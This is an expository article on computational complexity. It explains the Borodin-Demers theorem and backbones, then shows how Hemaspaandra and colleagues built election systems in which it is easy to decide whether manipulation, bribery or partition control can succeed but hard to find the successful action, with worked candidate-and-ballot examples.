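Hemaspaandra and Narváez (2016) give a full proof of a slightly stronger result in *The Opacity of Backbones*. Their construction assumes that some type of question is in NP ∩ coNP but not in P. Let *q* be an instance of it, such as "Does 91 have a prime factor below 10?" One checking program accepts exactly the valid proofs that the answer to *q* is yes, and another accepts exactly the valid proofs that it is no.

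The standard proof that SAT is NP-complete shows how to turn a checking program and a question *q* into a formula. Some variables stand for the bits of the proposed proof, and others record the computer's memory at each step of the check. The formula requires the check to start from *q*, each step to follow from the previous one according to the program, and the program to accept at the end. A satisfying assignment consists of a valid proof and a record of the program checking it, so the formula is unsatisfiable if no valid proof exists.

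Let Yes(*q*) be the formula for proofs of "yes" and No(*q*) the formula for proofs of "no". With one new variable z, the combined formula is:

(z and Yes(*q*)) or (not z and No(*q*))

The question *q* has an answer with a short proof, so one of the two halves is satisfiable. The combined formula is therefore satisfiable for every *q*, and we know this without knowing the answer to *q*.

Only one half of the combined formula can be satisfiable, because a question can't have valid proofs of both answers. If the answer is yes, No(*q*) is unsatisfiable, so every solution makes the left half true and has z = 1. Likewise, every solution has z = 0 if the answer is no, so the value of z in any solution gives the answer to *q*.

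If a polynomial-time algorithm could find a solution for every formula of this kind, we could answer *q* in polynomial time by writing the combined formula, running the algorithm on it and looking at z. But we chose a type of question that has no polynomial-time algorithm, so no such solution-finding algorithm exists.

For the two questions about 91, the solutions look like this:

| | Prime factor below 10? | Prime factor below 6? |
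|---|---|---|
| Answer | yes | no |
| Value of z in every solution | 1 | 0 |
| Proof inside the solution | the number 7 | the factorization 7 × 13 |
| Record of the check | 7 is below 10 and divides 91 | 7 and 13 are prime, their product is 91, and neither is below 6 |
| Satisfiable half | Yes(*q*) | No(*q*) |

In both columns the solution contains a factor of 91, so solving either formula also factors the number. Factoring 91 by hand is easy, but the same recipe can also build a formula in polynomial time for a number with hundreds of digits. We don't need to know the factors to build the formula, and it is certain to have a solution.

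The construction also shows why the proof assumes more than P ≠ NP. A problem in NP but not in coNP has short proofs for every "yes" instance but not for every "no" instance. The prover could still write the left half of the formula, but for some "no" instances, no assignment would make the right half true, and the formula would be unsatisfiable.

### Recognizing the formulas

We still need a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a given formula belongs to the set. Checking that it has the shape "(z and ...) or (not z and ...)" is not enough. Suppose someone combines the left half for "Does 91 have a prime factor below 6?" with the right half for "Does 91 have a prime factor below 10?" Each half is an output of the translation, but the left half requires a factor that doesn't exist and the right half requires a proof that 7 is not a factor, so the combined formula is unsatisfiable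 even though it has the right shape.

The algorithm must therefore recover the question behind each half and check that the two are the same. The usual translation from programs to formulas doesn't guarantee that it can, but in 1974 Zvi Galil noted that the translation can be made to produce formulas that reveal the program and input they came from. One simple way is to add clauses that are always true, such as "(a or not a)", and use the order of the two literals in each clause to encode the question in binary.

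With a translation of this kind, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the formula into its two halves, and read off a program and a question from each.
2. Check that the programs are the right ones and that both halves give the same question *q*.
3. Build the combined formula for *q* from scratch, and compare it with the given formula symbol by symbol.

The last step catches forgeries. If someone attached the label for *q* to an unrelated formula, the decoder would still read *q*, but the rebuilt formula would not match.

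A translation that lets a decoder recover each question from its formula must be one-to-one, meaning that different questions always produce different formulas. If two questions produced the same formula, the decoder couldn't tell which one it came from. The decoding must also be quick, which a one-to-one translation doesn't guarantee. Being one-to-one also helps in estimating how often the search is hard, because a hundred hard questions become a hundred different hard formulas.

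### How little of the solution is easy to find

The proof uses only the value of z from the solution, so even this one bit is hard to compute. Hemaspaandra and Narváez express this in terms of *backbones*, which are sets of variables that have the same values in every satisfying assignment. In the combined formula, z by itself is known to be a backbone, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute its value.

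They also construct satisfiable formulas in which it is hard to find out which variables are fixed. In place of z, the left half has many variables z1, z2, and so on, which must all be 1. The right half has equally many different variables, which must all be 0. Each group makes up at least 49 percent of all the variables in the formula. If the answer to *q* is yes, the left group is fixed and the right group is free. If the answer is no, the reverse holds.

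Naming a single fixed variable from either group reveals the answer. The remaining variables make up at most 2 percent of the total, and those inside the unsatisfiable half can take any value, so any backbone with at least 2 percent of the variables must include one from the two groups. Every formula in the set therefore has a backbone with at least 49 percent of its variables, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one with even 2 percent.

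### What counts as a solution

The gap between search and decision depends on the form a solution must take. Carleton and colleagues illustrate this with a trivial decision problem that accepts every input *q*. If the empty string counts as a proof, the search is trivial too. If a proof must instead establish either that the answer to *q* is yes or that it is no, finding one is as hard as answering *q*, even though the decision problem is the same.

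In *Easy Sets and Hard Certificate Schemes*, Hemaspaandra, Rothe and Wechsung study certificate schemes, which define what counts as a proof that an input belongs to a set. They show that a set has a scheme whose proofs are always easy to find exactly when the set is in P. Every Borodin-Demers set is in P, so it has such a scheme. The proof is the run of the algorithm that recognizes the set, which shows that a formula is satisfiable but doesn't contain a satisfying assignment.

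The form of a solution depends on the type of attack on the election. A manipulator needs a specific ballot to cast, so a proof that some winning ballot exists is not enough.

### Why the procedure for SAT doesn't help

The theorem can seem to conflict with the fact that search reduces to decision for SAT. In *Juris Hartmanis and Two Golden Rules*, Lane Hemaspaandra reports that many bright students argue from this fact that a Borodin-Demers set can't exist. Hemaspaandra and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of concluding that the theorem refutes the reduction for SAT.

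The procedure at the start of this section uses an oracle that decides whether any given formula is satisfiable, but the recognition algorithm for a Borodin-Demers set B decides only whether a formula is in B.

With an oracle for B, the procedure fails on the combined formula for "Does 91 have a prime factor below 10?" Setting z = 1 and simplifying leaves Yes(*q*), which no longer has the two-part form, so it is not in B and the oracle answers no. Setting z = 0 leaves No(*q*), and the oracle answers no again. Yes(*q*) is satisfiable and No(*q*) is not, but the oracle gives the same answer for both, so the procedure cannot choose a value for z, the first variable.

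An oracle for SAT would distinguish the two formulas and find a solution. But deciding whether Yes(*q*) is satisfiable is the same as answering *q*, which by assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can do. The theorem therefore does not contradict the procedure for SAT. It shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for recognizing some satisfiable formulas can't always replace the oracle for SAT.

### Origins of the theorem

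Allan Borodin and Alan Demers described the underlying idea in a 1976 Cornell University technical report, which they never published in any other form. That year, Leslie Valiant published a related result on the difference between evaluating a function and checking a proposed value. According to Hemaspaandra and colleagues, neither paper contains the theorem in the form given above, but it follows readily from their results.

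They credit that form to Juris Hartmanis, a founder of computational complexity theory, who always attributed it to Borodin and Demers. As far as they know, it first appeared in print in 1987, in the doctoral thesis that Lane Hemaspaandra wrote under Hartmanis. Hartmanis loved to teach the theorem, and Hemaspaandra now teaches it with a one-slide proof. Hemaspaandra notes that many people who haven't heard of the theorem would accept its assumption but reject its conclusion. It is still unknown whether the converse holds, meaning that a Borodin-Demers set can exist only if P ≠ NP ∩ coNP.

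Researchers had rarely used the theorem, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues knew of no application outside complexity theory before their work on elections. Hemaspaandra and Narváez later studied backbones partly to find out whether the election results were an isolated oddity.

### A gap under a different assumption

Bellare and Goldwasser (1994), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, separate search from decision in another way. They assume that deterministic and nondeterministic double-exponential time are different, and from this they derive a problem in NP for which search does not reduce to decision. The assumption resembles P ≠ NP but concerns vastly longer computations, in which the number of steps can be exponential in 2^*n* for an input of length *n*.

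One can get a result of this kind by making the instances of a problem very sparse. The construction starts with a yes-or-no question about whole numbers that can be answered in nondeterministic double-exponential time but not in deterministic double-exponential time. The new set contains a string of 2^*m* ones for each number *m* whose answer is yes. The strings are so long that checking a proof takes only polynomial time in their length, so the set is in NP.

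Among all strings of up to a million symbols, only 20 have the right form to belong to the set. A search procedure that queries the decision oracle on these strings can therefore get at most 20 useful bits. One could replace the oracle by trying all 2^20 (about a million) patterns of answers and checking whether any leads to a valid proof. In general, the number of patterns is polynomial in the length of the input. So if search reduced to decision, this method would decide membership in polynomial time, and the original question would have a deterministic double-exponential algorithm after all.

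This argument works whatever form the proofs take, whereas the gap in a Borodin-Demers set depends on asking for a satisfying assignment. But the decision problem in the thinly spread set is itself outside P, so an attacker facing such a problem would have no quick way to tell whether an attack exists. The argument shows only that an oracle for the decision problem would not be enough to find solutions. Building an election in which it is easy to tell that an attack exists and hard only to find one requires a Borodin-Demers set.

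## A voting system in which the winning vote must solve a formula

E1, the system for manipulation, is the simplest of the election systems that Hemaspaandra and colleagues built on a Borodin-Demers set. Such a set, B, contains formulas that are easy to recognize and certain to be satisfiable but hard to solve. In an E1 election, the candidates' names encode such a formula, and each ballot encodes an assignment to its variables. Only voters whose assignments satisfy the formula affect who wins.

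Hemaspaandra and colleagues finished the preprint on 29 February 2012 and revised it six days later. They presented a twelve-page version at the 2013 Symposium on Theoretical Aspects of Computer Science and published the 42-page journal article in *ACM Transactions on Computation Theory* in March 2020.

### The rules of E1

Every candidate's name is a string of zeros and ones. The winners of an E1 election come out of four steps:

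1. Sort the candidates by name, and write down the last bit of each name in that order. If the resulting string is not the code of a formula in B, nobody wins.
2. Give each candidate a value. The first, third, fifth and so on in the sorted list count as 1, and the second, fourth, sixth and so on count as 0.
3. Read each ballot from the bottom up, replacing the candidates with their values. With *k* candidates, stop after ⌊*k*/2⌋ − 1 places, which is one short of half, rounded down. The first value is the voter's setting for the first variable, the second value is for the second variable, and so on. Ignore any values left over.
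4. If a voter's assignment satisfies the formula, that voter's first choice is a winner.

The ballots must have room for all the variables, so the proof assumes that a formula with *d* variables has a code of at least 2*d* + 2 bits. This assumption is harmless because one can pad a code that is too short.

A candidate's number of supporters makes no difference. If a thousand voters rank Ann first but none of their ballots solves the formula, and one voter ranks Cleo first with a ballot that does, Cleo is the only winner. If a second voter solves it with Ann ranked first, Ann and Cleo both win. E1 treats all voters alike, since the result does not depend on their names or the order in which the ballots arrive, but it does not treat all candidates alike.

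### An election with eight candidates

A small example needs only a very limited code for formulas, covering those of the form "(x or y) and (x or z) and (y or z)", where any of the six literals may be negated. The code for a formula is 11 followed by one bit for each literal, which is 1 if the literal is plain and 0 if it is negated. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)" becomes 11110100.

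Let the toy version of B contain all formulas of this form. Each clause rules out two of the eight assignments, so three clauses rule out at most six, and at least two remain. We therefore know, without looking for a solution, that any eight-bit string starting with 11 encodes a satisfiable formula. The toy set lacks only the third property of a Borodin-Demers set, because anyone can solve a formula with three variables by trying all eight assignments.

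To write 11110100 into an election, we number eight candidates from 000 to 111 and attach one bit of the code to each number. Nicknames make the ballots easier to read:

| Nickname | Name | Last bit of the name | Value on a ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0011 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0101 | 1 | 1 |
| Dora | 0111 | 1 | 0 |
| Ed | 1000 | 0 | 1 |
| Fay | 1011 | 1 | 0 |
| Gus | 1100 | 0 | 1 |
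| Hal | 1110 | 0 | 0 |

The third column, read downward, is the code of the formula. The fourth column is for decoding ballots. With eight candidates, E1 uses the bottom three places, which are enough for x, y and z.

Suppose a strategic voter wants Cleo to win and submits this ballot:

Cleo > Ann > Ben > Dora > Fay > Gus > Ed > Hal

From the bottom up, Hal gives x = 0, Ed gives y = 1 and Gus gives z = 1. The clause "not y or not z" is false, so the ballot does nothing for Cleo. Now let the voter exchange Fay and Gus:

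Cleo > Ann > Ben > Dora > Gus > Fay > Ed > Hal

Fay gives z = 0 instead, all three clauses are true, and Cleo wins.

The formula's only other solution is x = 1, y = 0, z = 1. Of the 5,040 ballots with Cleo on top, 1,440 encode one of the two solutions, so a voter who guesses a few times will probably succeed. If a formula has a hundred variables and only one solution, a voter has practically no chance of guessing it.

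If Ann's name were 0000 instead of 0001, the last bits would be 01110100. That does not encode a formula in the toy set, so nobody could win, however the voters voted.

### Room for any favorite

A strategic voter can put any candidate first and still encode any assignment. For example, Cleo is one of the four candidates who count as 1. Putting her first leaves Ann, Ed and Gus, who are enough even for x = y = z = 1.

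In general, *k* candidates include at least ⌊*k*/2⌋ of each value. Setting the favorite aside leaves at least ⌊*k*/2⌋ − 1 of each, which is the number of places that E1 reads.

The proof would fail if we read one more place on each ballot. Suppose the formula had four variables and we read four places. Cleo's supporter could not spell 1111, because only three other candidates have the value 1. If 1111 were the formula's only solution, Cleo could not win, but Ben, who counts as 0, could. To decide whether a given candidate can win, we would have to determine whether any assignment that the candidate's supporters can spell satisfies the formula. That might not be easy, even if we know that the formula is satisfiable.

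### Counting and deciding are easy, but finding the vote is hard

The proof must show that E1's winner problem is in P, that deciding whether a manipulation exists is in P, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a successful vote in every case where one exists.

The winner problem is the easiest part. Sorting the names and reading off their last bits is quick. A polynomial-time algorithm recognizes the formulas in B, which handles the case where nobody wins. If the formula is in B, we decode each ballot, insert its values into the formula and check whether the formula is true. We don't have to search for an assignment, because the voters have supplied the ones to check.

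To decide whether the strategic voters can make a candidate *p* win, we again start with the formula:

- If it is not in B, the answer is no, since nobody can win.
- If it is in B and there is at least one strategic voter, the answer is yes. The formula has a satisfying assignment, and some ballot with *p* on top encodes it.
- If it is in B but the list of strategic voters is empty, which the definition of the problem allows, we count the votes and see whether *p* has already won.

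All three checks take polynomial time. In the second case, we know that a successful ballot exists only because every formula in B is satisfiable. The answer does not depend on which candidate *p* is or how the other voters have voted. If we replaced B with SAT, the second case would require deciding whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable, which is NP-complete.

For the third claim, suppose that some polynomial-time algorithm could always find a successful vote under E1. We could then use it to solve any formula F in B:

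1. Create one candidate for each bit of F's code, and name them as in the example, by attaching the bits to consecutive numbers.
2. Let the election have a single voter, who is strategic, and let *p* be any of the candidates.
3. Run the algorithm. It must return a ballot, since we know that one exists.
4. Decode the bottom part of the ballot.

With no other voters, *p* can win only if this ballot encodes a satisfying assignment, so step 4 produces a solution of F. Every step takes polynomial time, and the method works for every formula in B. But B is a Borodin-Demers set, so no polynomial-time method can solve all its formulas, and therefore the algorithm we supposed cannot exist.

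The argument also works for elections with more than one voter. We can add any number of voters who rank someone other than *p* first. None of them can make *p* a winner, so the strategic voter still has to solve the formula. Some manipulation problems become hard only when a coalition has to coordinate or when votes have different weights. This result needs only one strategic voter and no weights, although it also holds for larger coalitions and weighted voters.

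In practice a voter may want to know the best candidate she can elect. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, note that this is effectively the same problem as deciding whether she can elect a given candidate, because she can ask that question about each candidate in turn. Under E1 with a formula in B, the answer is yes for every candidate, including her true favorite. Hemaspaandra and colleagues illustrate the resulting frustration with an adviser who tells a voter that some vote would elect Barack Obama and adds, "but I have no idea what those votes are."

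### Why the greedy procedure fails

The greedy procedure of Bartholdi and colleagues, which fills a ballot from the top, cannot find the winning vote. Conitzer and Walsh state three conditions under which the procedure works: the voting rule must be quick to run, it must elect the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate's score must not fall when a voter changes a ballot without moving anyone from below that candidate to above.

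This last condition lets the procedure test a ballot before it is complete. Suppose the procedure has put Cleo first and is trying Ann in second place. It can fill the remaining places in any order and compare Ann's score with Cleo's, because rearranging the candidates below Ann changes neither score.

E1 lacks this property. In the example, Fay and Gus are both ranked far below Cleo, yet swapping them makes her win instead of lose. If only the top half of a ballot is filled in, we cannot tell whether she will win.

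### Stopping a candidate from winning

E1 doesn't separate search from decision for destructive manipulation, because a voter who wants to stop Cleo can rank someone else first. Her ballot then cannot help Cleo, whatever assignment it encodes. If Cleo still wins because of other voters, no ballot this voter cast could have stopped Cleo.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues therefore define a second system, E2, which makes a voter solve the formula in order to do damage. The candidates' names and the ballots encode the formula and the assignments in the same way, but the winners are different:

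| | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is not in B | nobody wins | nobody wins |
| It is in B, and no ballot solves it | nobody wins | everybody wins |
| It is in B, and at least one ballot solves it | the first choices of all voters who solved it win | nobody wins |

Under E2, the first of the two ballots above would elect all eight candidates if it were the only vote, and the second would elect none. The first place on the ballot no longer matters.

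The winner problem is still in P, since it involves the same checks. Deciding whether the strategic voters can stop *p* is also easy. If the formula is not in B, *p* has already lost. If the formula is in B and there is at least one strategic voter, they can stop *p*, because some ballot solves the formula and makes everyone lose. If there are no strategic voters, we count the votes.

We show that the search is hard using the same one-voter election as before. The only way to stop *p* is to submit a ballot that solves the formula, so an efficient way to find such ballots would again let us solve every formula in B efficiently.

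The attack also defeats the voter's own favorite. It still counts as successful destructive manipulation, because the only goal is to make a particular candidate lose.

### Bribery

E1 also works for constructive bribery, and E2 for destructive bribery. In both, the briber may replace up to *b* of the existing ballots.

If the formula is in B, there is at least one voter, and *b* is at least 1, the answer to the decision problem is yes. The briber needs only one ballot that encodes a solution, with the preferred candidate on top if the aim is to make that candidate win. If there are no voters or no bribes, the result cannot change, so we find the answer by counting the votes. If the formula is not in B, nobody wins under either system, so constructive bribery always fails and destructive bribery always succeeds.

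For the search problem, we write a formula from B into the candidates' names, add one voter with an arbitrary ballot, and allow one bribe. An algorithm that finds successful bribes will normally return a new ballot that solves the formula. If it reports instead that no bribe is needed, the original ballot already solves the formula. Either way, we get a satisfying assignment, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find a successful bribe in every case where one exists.

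Under the three-voter rule of Faliszewski and colleagues, a briber could replace the ballot that contained the formula. In E1 and E2, the candidates' names contain the formula, so neither a strategic vote nor a bribe can alter it. An attack that divides the candidates into groups would split the formula, which is one reason partition attacks need other systems.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues define bribery with equally weighted votes and equal prices because the result is most striking in that case. They report that essentially the same proofs establish the result when voters differ in weight, price or both.

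### Why the vote can't be found one piece at a time

The step-by-step method for SAT queries its oracle about one variable at a time, and each variable has only two possible values. In manipulation, the smallest thing we can fix is an entire ballot. If we fix one strategic voter's ballot and treat her as an ordinary voter, we get another manipulation problem with one fewer strategic voter. But we can't ask the oracle whether some winning ballot has Hal last and Ed second to last, because the definition of the problem doesn't allow partly filled-in ballots.

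With *k* candidates there are *k*! possible ballots, so choosing a ballot means picking one of *k*! options instead of one of two. Eight candidates give 40,320 options, and a hundred give more than 10^157. Bribery has the same difficulty, because the briber has only two options when deciding whether to bribe a particular voter, but *k*! options for that voter's new ballot.

The translations that overcome this obstacle for NP-complete attacks are not available here, because E1's decision problem is in P.

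An oracle for E1's decision problem doesn't help find the winning vote. Its answer depends only on whether the formula in the names is in B, if there is a strategic voter, or on who has won, if every ballot is fixed. We can work out both in polynomial time. If search reduced to decision for E1, we could therefore replace the oracle with our own calculations and find the vote in polynomial time, which the proof has ruled out.

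None of this proves that manipulation must behave this way, since a problem that lacks one obvious step-by-step method might have a cleverer one. The construction shows that manipulation does behave this way, assuming that a Borodin-Demers set exists. Hemaspaandra (2018), in *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity*, attributes the separation to the unexpected fact that about half of the natural election-attack problems don't seem to be nicely self-reducible.

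### With few candidates, the gap disappears

The number of possible ballots is an obstacle only if the number of candidates can grow. With three candidates there are six ballots, and a coalition can choose its members' votes one at a time. After confirming that success is possible, it tries each of the six ballots for the first member and asks the decision oracle whether the coalition can still succeed with that vote fixed. It keeps the first ballot for which the answer is yes and moves on to the next member. A coalition of ten needs at most 60 of these queries.

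This works under every election system, even if the votes have different weights. Search therefore reduces to decision for manipulation with any fixed number of candidates.

If the winner problem is in P, all votes count equally and the number of candidates is fixed, the coalition doesn't even need an oracle. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, observe that the outcome depends only on how many members cast each ballot. For *n* members and *m* candidates, there are at most (*n* + 1)^(*m*!) combinations, because each of the *m*! ballots has between 0 and *n* members casting it. Since *m* is fixed, this number is polynomial in *n*, and the coalition can try every combination and keep one that succeeds.

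For ten members and three candidates, the bound is 11^6, or about 1.8 million, but the exact number of combinations is only 3,003. With five candidates, the exponent rises to 120 and the number of combinations to about 2.5 × 10^14, so an algorithm can run in polynomial time and still be of little use.

The same kind of counting solves bribery when all votes have equal weight and all voters have the same price. The briber only has to choose how many voters to move from each ranking to each other ranking, and for a fixed number of candidates there are polynomially many such choices.

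Weighted votes can make manipulation by a coalition hard even with few candidates. Conitzer and colleagues studied nine voting rules and found that weighted manipulation becomes hard at three, four or seven candidates, or never, depending on the rule and the aim. But in the hard cases the decision problem is hard too, so they are not examples of a gap between search and decision.

Under E1 and E2, the number of candidates also limits the formula directly. The formula's code can't have more bits than there are candidates, and with eight candidates the formula can't have more than three variables.

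## Voting systems in which the winning partition must solve a formula

Under E1, a strategic voter or a briber has to write a ballot that contains a solution of the puzzle formula, which is the formula from B that the candidates' names encode. A chair who partitions an election writes no ballots and only decides who goes into which group, so the division into groups has to encode the solution. Hemaspaandra and colleagues designed four more election systems in which every successful partition encodes a solution this way. One is for partition of voters and one is for run-off partition of candidates. Partition of candidates needs two, one for each tie rule.

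### What a partition does to the information in an election

E1 is not suitable for partition of candidates, because removing even one candidate can change both the code spelled by the names and the meaning of the ballots. In the eight-candidate election from Ann to Hal, the last bits of the names spelled 11110100. Suppose the chair puts Ann in one group and the other seven candidates in another. The last bits of those seven names spell 1110100, which is not the code of any formula in the toy set. Ben moves up to first place in the sorted list, so he counts as 1 instead of 0, and the value of every candidate after him also flips.

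Partitioning the candidates also removes information from the votes, which are "masked down", as Chavrimootoo and colleagues put it, to the candidates present in each round. If only Ann and Dora are in a group, the vote Cleo > Ann > Ben > Dora becomes Ann > Dora. Hemaspaandra and colleagues stress that using the missing part of a vote would be cheating, so their systems for candidate partition ignore the votes and keep all the information they need in the candidates' names, which the chair can move between groups but can't alter.

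In partition of voters, all the candidates take part in the first round. But only those who advance take part in the final, so it is missing most of the names and, with them, the formula.

The rule also takes only a set of candidates and a collection of votes as input, and the same input must produce the same winners in a first round, a final or an ordinary one-round election. The prover therefore can't write a rule that checks an assignment in the first round and then elects the chair's favorite in the final.

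Most of the complications come from inputs that the prover didn't plan for. Proving that the search is hard requires only one well-formed election for each formula, but the decision problem has to be easy for every election, including those missing some of the necessary candidates or voters.

### Partition of voters

E3, the system for partition of voters, takes the formula from the last bits of the candidates' names, as E1 does. It uses only the first choices from the ballots. If the formula has *d* variables, the first 2*d* candidates in the sorted list form *d* pairs, one for each variable. A first choice for the earlier member of a pair sets that variable to 0, and a first choice for the later member sets it to 1. A group of voters spells an assignment if it has exactly one voter for each pair.

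The winner depends on the first of these four cases that applies:

1. If there are at most two candidates, the last candidate by name wins.
2. If there are no voters, or if two voters have the same first choice, the first candidate by name wins.
3. If the names encode a formula in B and the voters spell a solution of it or the complement of a solution, the first candidate by name wins. The complement of an assignment reverses every value.
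4. Otherwise, the last candidate by name wins.

A formula with two variables is enough for an example. Let the toy version of B contain the four formulas that join "x" or "not x" to "y" or "not y" with "and", each of which has exactly one solution. Coded in the same way as the formula in the eight-candidate election, "x and not y" becomes 1110. Four candidates can encode it:

| Nickname | Name | Last bit of the name | Meaning of a first choice |
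|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 001 | 1 | x = 0 |
| Ben | 011 | 1 | x = 1 |
| Cleo | 101 | 1 | y = 0 |
| Dora | 110 | 0 | y = 1 |

There are four voters, each with a different first choice, and the chair wants Ann to win. The chair can divide them into two groups of two in three ways:

| First choices in one group | First choices in the other | Assignments (x, y) | First-round winners | Overall winner |
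|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Cleo | Ann, Dora | 1, 0 and 0, 1 | Ann and Ann | Ann |
| Ben, Dora | Ann, Cleo | 1, 1 and 0, 0 | Dora and Dora | Dora |
| Ann, Ben | Cleo, Dora | none | Dora and Dora | Dora |

In the top row, one group encodes the solution, x = 1 and y = 0, and the other encodes its complement. Ann wins both groups, even though no voter in one of them ranks her first. She is then the only finalist, so the rule for at most two candidates elects her. Each of the remaining five splits leaves one group with at most one voter, and Dora wins under all of them.

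Ann has to win both groups because she would lose a final against Dora, the candidate whose name comes last. When one group encodes a solution, the other always encodes its complement, so the rule has to accept complements of solutions too.

### Testing whether the chair can succeed

If there are at most two candidates, the last one by name wins whatever the chair does. With three or more, the chair can make the last candidate win if there is at least one voter, by putting one voter alone in a group. Every formula in B has at least two variables (leaving out formulas with fewer is harmless because they are easy to solve), so a single voter can't encode an assignment. The last candidate therefore wins that group and then the final.

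The first candidate by name can win in exactly four situations:

- There are no voters.
- Two voters have the same first choice.
- The names encode a formula in B, and all the voters together spell a solution or the complement of one.
- The names encode a formula in B, and each of the first 2*d* candidates is the first choice of exactly one voter, with no voters left over.

In the first three situations, the chair can leave all the voters in one group. In the fourth, the chair must divide them, and a successful division exists because every formula in B has a solution.

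No other situation helps the first candidate. If all the first choices are different and both groups have voters, each group must spell an assignment. Because the groups share no first choice, they take opposite members of every pair and together use all 2*d* candidates. Candidates other than the first and the last never win. All these conditions are quick to check, so the decision problem is in P.

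The search is hard for the same reason as under E1. For any formula F in B, we can build an election whose candidates' names encode F and whose 2*d* voters each have a different top choice among the first 2*d* candidates. In any partition that makes the first candidate win, one of the two groups must encode a solution to F. We can find that solution by taking either group and testing its assignment and the complement. A polynomial-time method for finding successful partitions would therefore let us solve every formula in B in polynomial time.

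E3 always elects exactly one candidate, so first-round ties never occur and the result holds under both tie rules. It also holds for destructive control. The chair can stop a candidate *p* from winning exactly when the chair can make some other candidate *q* win, which we can test for each *q* in turn. (The 2012 preprint mistakenly gives the test as whether *p* can win.) For the search problem, we let *p* be the last candidate, Dora. The chair can then stop Dora only by getting Ann elected, which requires solving the formula.

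The same attack can work very differently on a familiar rule such as veto, which Maushagen and Rothe studied. In veto, each voter gives one point to every candidate except their last choice. With ties eliminate and at least three candidates, the chair can make Cleo win exactly when every rival is ranked last on at least one ballot. Suppose that three of five voters rank Cleo last, one ranks Ann last and one ranks Ben last. The chair puts the three who veto Cleo in one group, where Ann and Ben tie with three points each and are eliminated. In the other group, Cleo has two points and her rivals have one each. She is the only finalist and wins, although a majority ranked her last.

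Whenever the veto test gives a yes, the chair can use the same division, with the voters who veto the favorite in one group and everyone else in the other. For destructive control of this type, the answer is always yes if there are at least three candidates. To stop Cleo, the chair picks any rival, say Ann, and puts the voters who veto Ann in a separate group. In that group, Cleo at best ties with Ben, and in the other she at best ties with Ann, so she never advances. In both algorithms, the reason for a yes is a partition that the chair can use, whereas under E3 the reason is that the formula belongs to B, which doesn't show how to divide the voters.

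### Run-off partition of candidates

For candidate partition, the candidates' names must encode both the formula and the assignment. The preprint uses the label E5 for two different systems, so the run-off system is called E6 here.

Let F be the *k*-bit code of a formula in B with *d* variables. Two candidates, F0 and F1, have names formed by adding 0 or 1 to the end of F. The other 2*d* are assignment candidates, one for each value of each variable. Their names are consecutive 5*k*-bit binary numbers, much longer than F0 and F1, so that the rule can distinguish the two kinds of candidate.

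E6 has only three ways to win:

| Candidates in the election | Winner |
|---|---|
| F0 and one assignment candidate per variable, together spelling a solution of F | F0 |
| F1 and one assignment candidate per variable, with any values | F1 |
| F0 and F1, with nobody else | F0 |
| any other set | nobody |

For the formula "x and not y", the code is 1110, and F0 and F1 are 11100 and 11101. With the assignment candidates x=0, x=1, y=0 and y=1, there are six candidates. A chair who wants F0 to win can make these two groups:

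- F0, x=1 and y=0
- F1, x=0 and y=1

F0 wins the first group because the other two candidates in it encode the solution. F1 wins the second group because that group has one value for each variable, even though the assignment x = 0, y = 1 doesn't satisfy the formula. F0 then beats F1 in the final. Of the 32 ways to split the six candidates into two groups, this is the only one that works.

The preprint gives the example of a 1,000-bit formula with 27 variables, which produces 54 assignment candidates with names of 5,000 bits each. Adding F0 and F1 makes 56 candidates, which can be split into two groups in about 3.6 × 10^16 ways. In about 134 million of these splits, F0 and F1 are in different groups and each group contains one value for every variable. Of those, only the splits in which the values in F0's group satisfy the formula are successful.

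### Why the second formula candidate is needed

F1 may seem unnecessary. In a simpler system, F0 could win its group if the assignment candidates there encoded a solution to F, and then win the final on its own. The chair would put the unused assignment candidates in the other group, which would have no winner. If all 2*d* assignment candidates were running, finding a successful partition would still mean solving F.

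But some candidates may be missing from the input. In the combined formula for a question *q*, such as "Does 91 have a prime factor below 10?", z = 1 means yes and z = 0 means no. If the candidate for z = 1 were missing, F0 could win under the simpler system exactly when F had a solution with z = 0, that is, when the answer to *q* was no. The decision problem would then be at least as hard as answering *q*.

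A satisfiable formula F can still have no solution within a restricted family of assignments. If one candidate is missing for each of *r* variables, only 2^(*d* − *r*) of the 2^*d* assignments are still available, and F may have no solution among them.

Under E6, F0 can win overall only by meeting F1 in the final, so F1 must also win its group. F1's group must therefore contain exactly one value for each variable, as F0's does. These two disjoint sets use all 2*d* assignment candidates, so if one candidate is missing, the answer to the decision problem is no, even when the remaining candidates could encode a solution. An extra candidate also rules out a winning partition, because whichever group it joined would contain one that doesn't belong there.

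We decide whether F0 can win by checking that F is in B and that the candidates are exactly F0, F1 and the complete set of assignment candidates. No other favorite can win. E3 has the same safeguard, since Ann must win both groups and no voter can be left over.

E6 never elects more than one candidate, so it too works under both tie rules.

### When one group has a bye

In partition of candidates, one group gets a bye to the final, so the rule cannot check that group's members in the first round. It has to check them in the final, but it must return the same winners for a given set of candidates in either round. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call the two proofs for this attack "perhaps the trickiest" of the partition proofs.

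E4 is for constructive control when ties promote. It has a single formula candidate, whose name contains F, and 2*d* assignment candidates, whose names also contain F and the value that each one represents. These are the winners:

| Candidates in the election | Winners |
|---|---|
| the formula candidate and one assignment candidate per variable, spelling a solution of F or the complement of one | only the formula candidate |
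| the formula candidate and any other selection of F's assignment candidates, including none | everyone except the formula candidate |
| any other set | everyone |

For "x and not y" there are five candidates. The chair can put the formula candidate in the first round with x=1 and y=0 and give x=0 and y=1 the bye. The formula candidate is then the only winner of the first round, because the two assignments alongside it form the solution. In the final it meets x=0 and y=1, which form the complement, and wins again. The chair also succeeds by swapping the two pairs of assignment candidates, but none of the other 30 possible choices works.

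The rule that everyone wins in most other elections prevents the chair from simply discarding assignment candidates. If some of them compete in a first round without the formula candidate, they all win, and because ties promote, they all reach the final. To eliminate any of them but keep the formula candidate, the chair must put the formula candidate in the same first round and have it win. That requires a solution or its complement, and the candidates with a bye must then pass the same check in the final.

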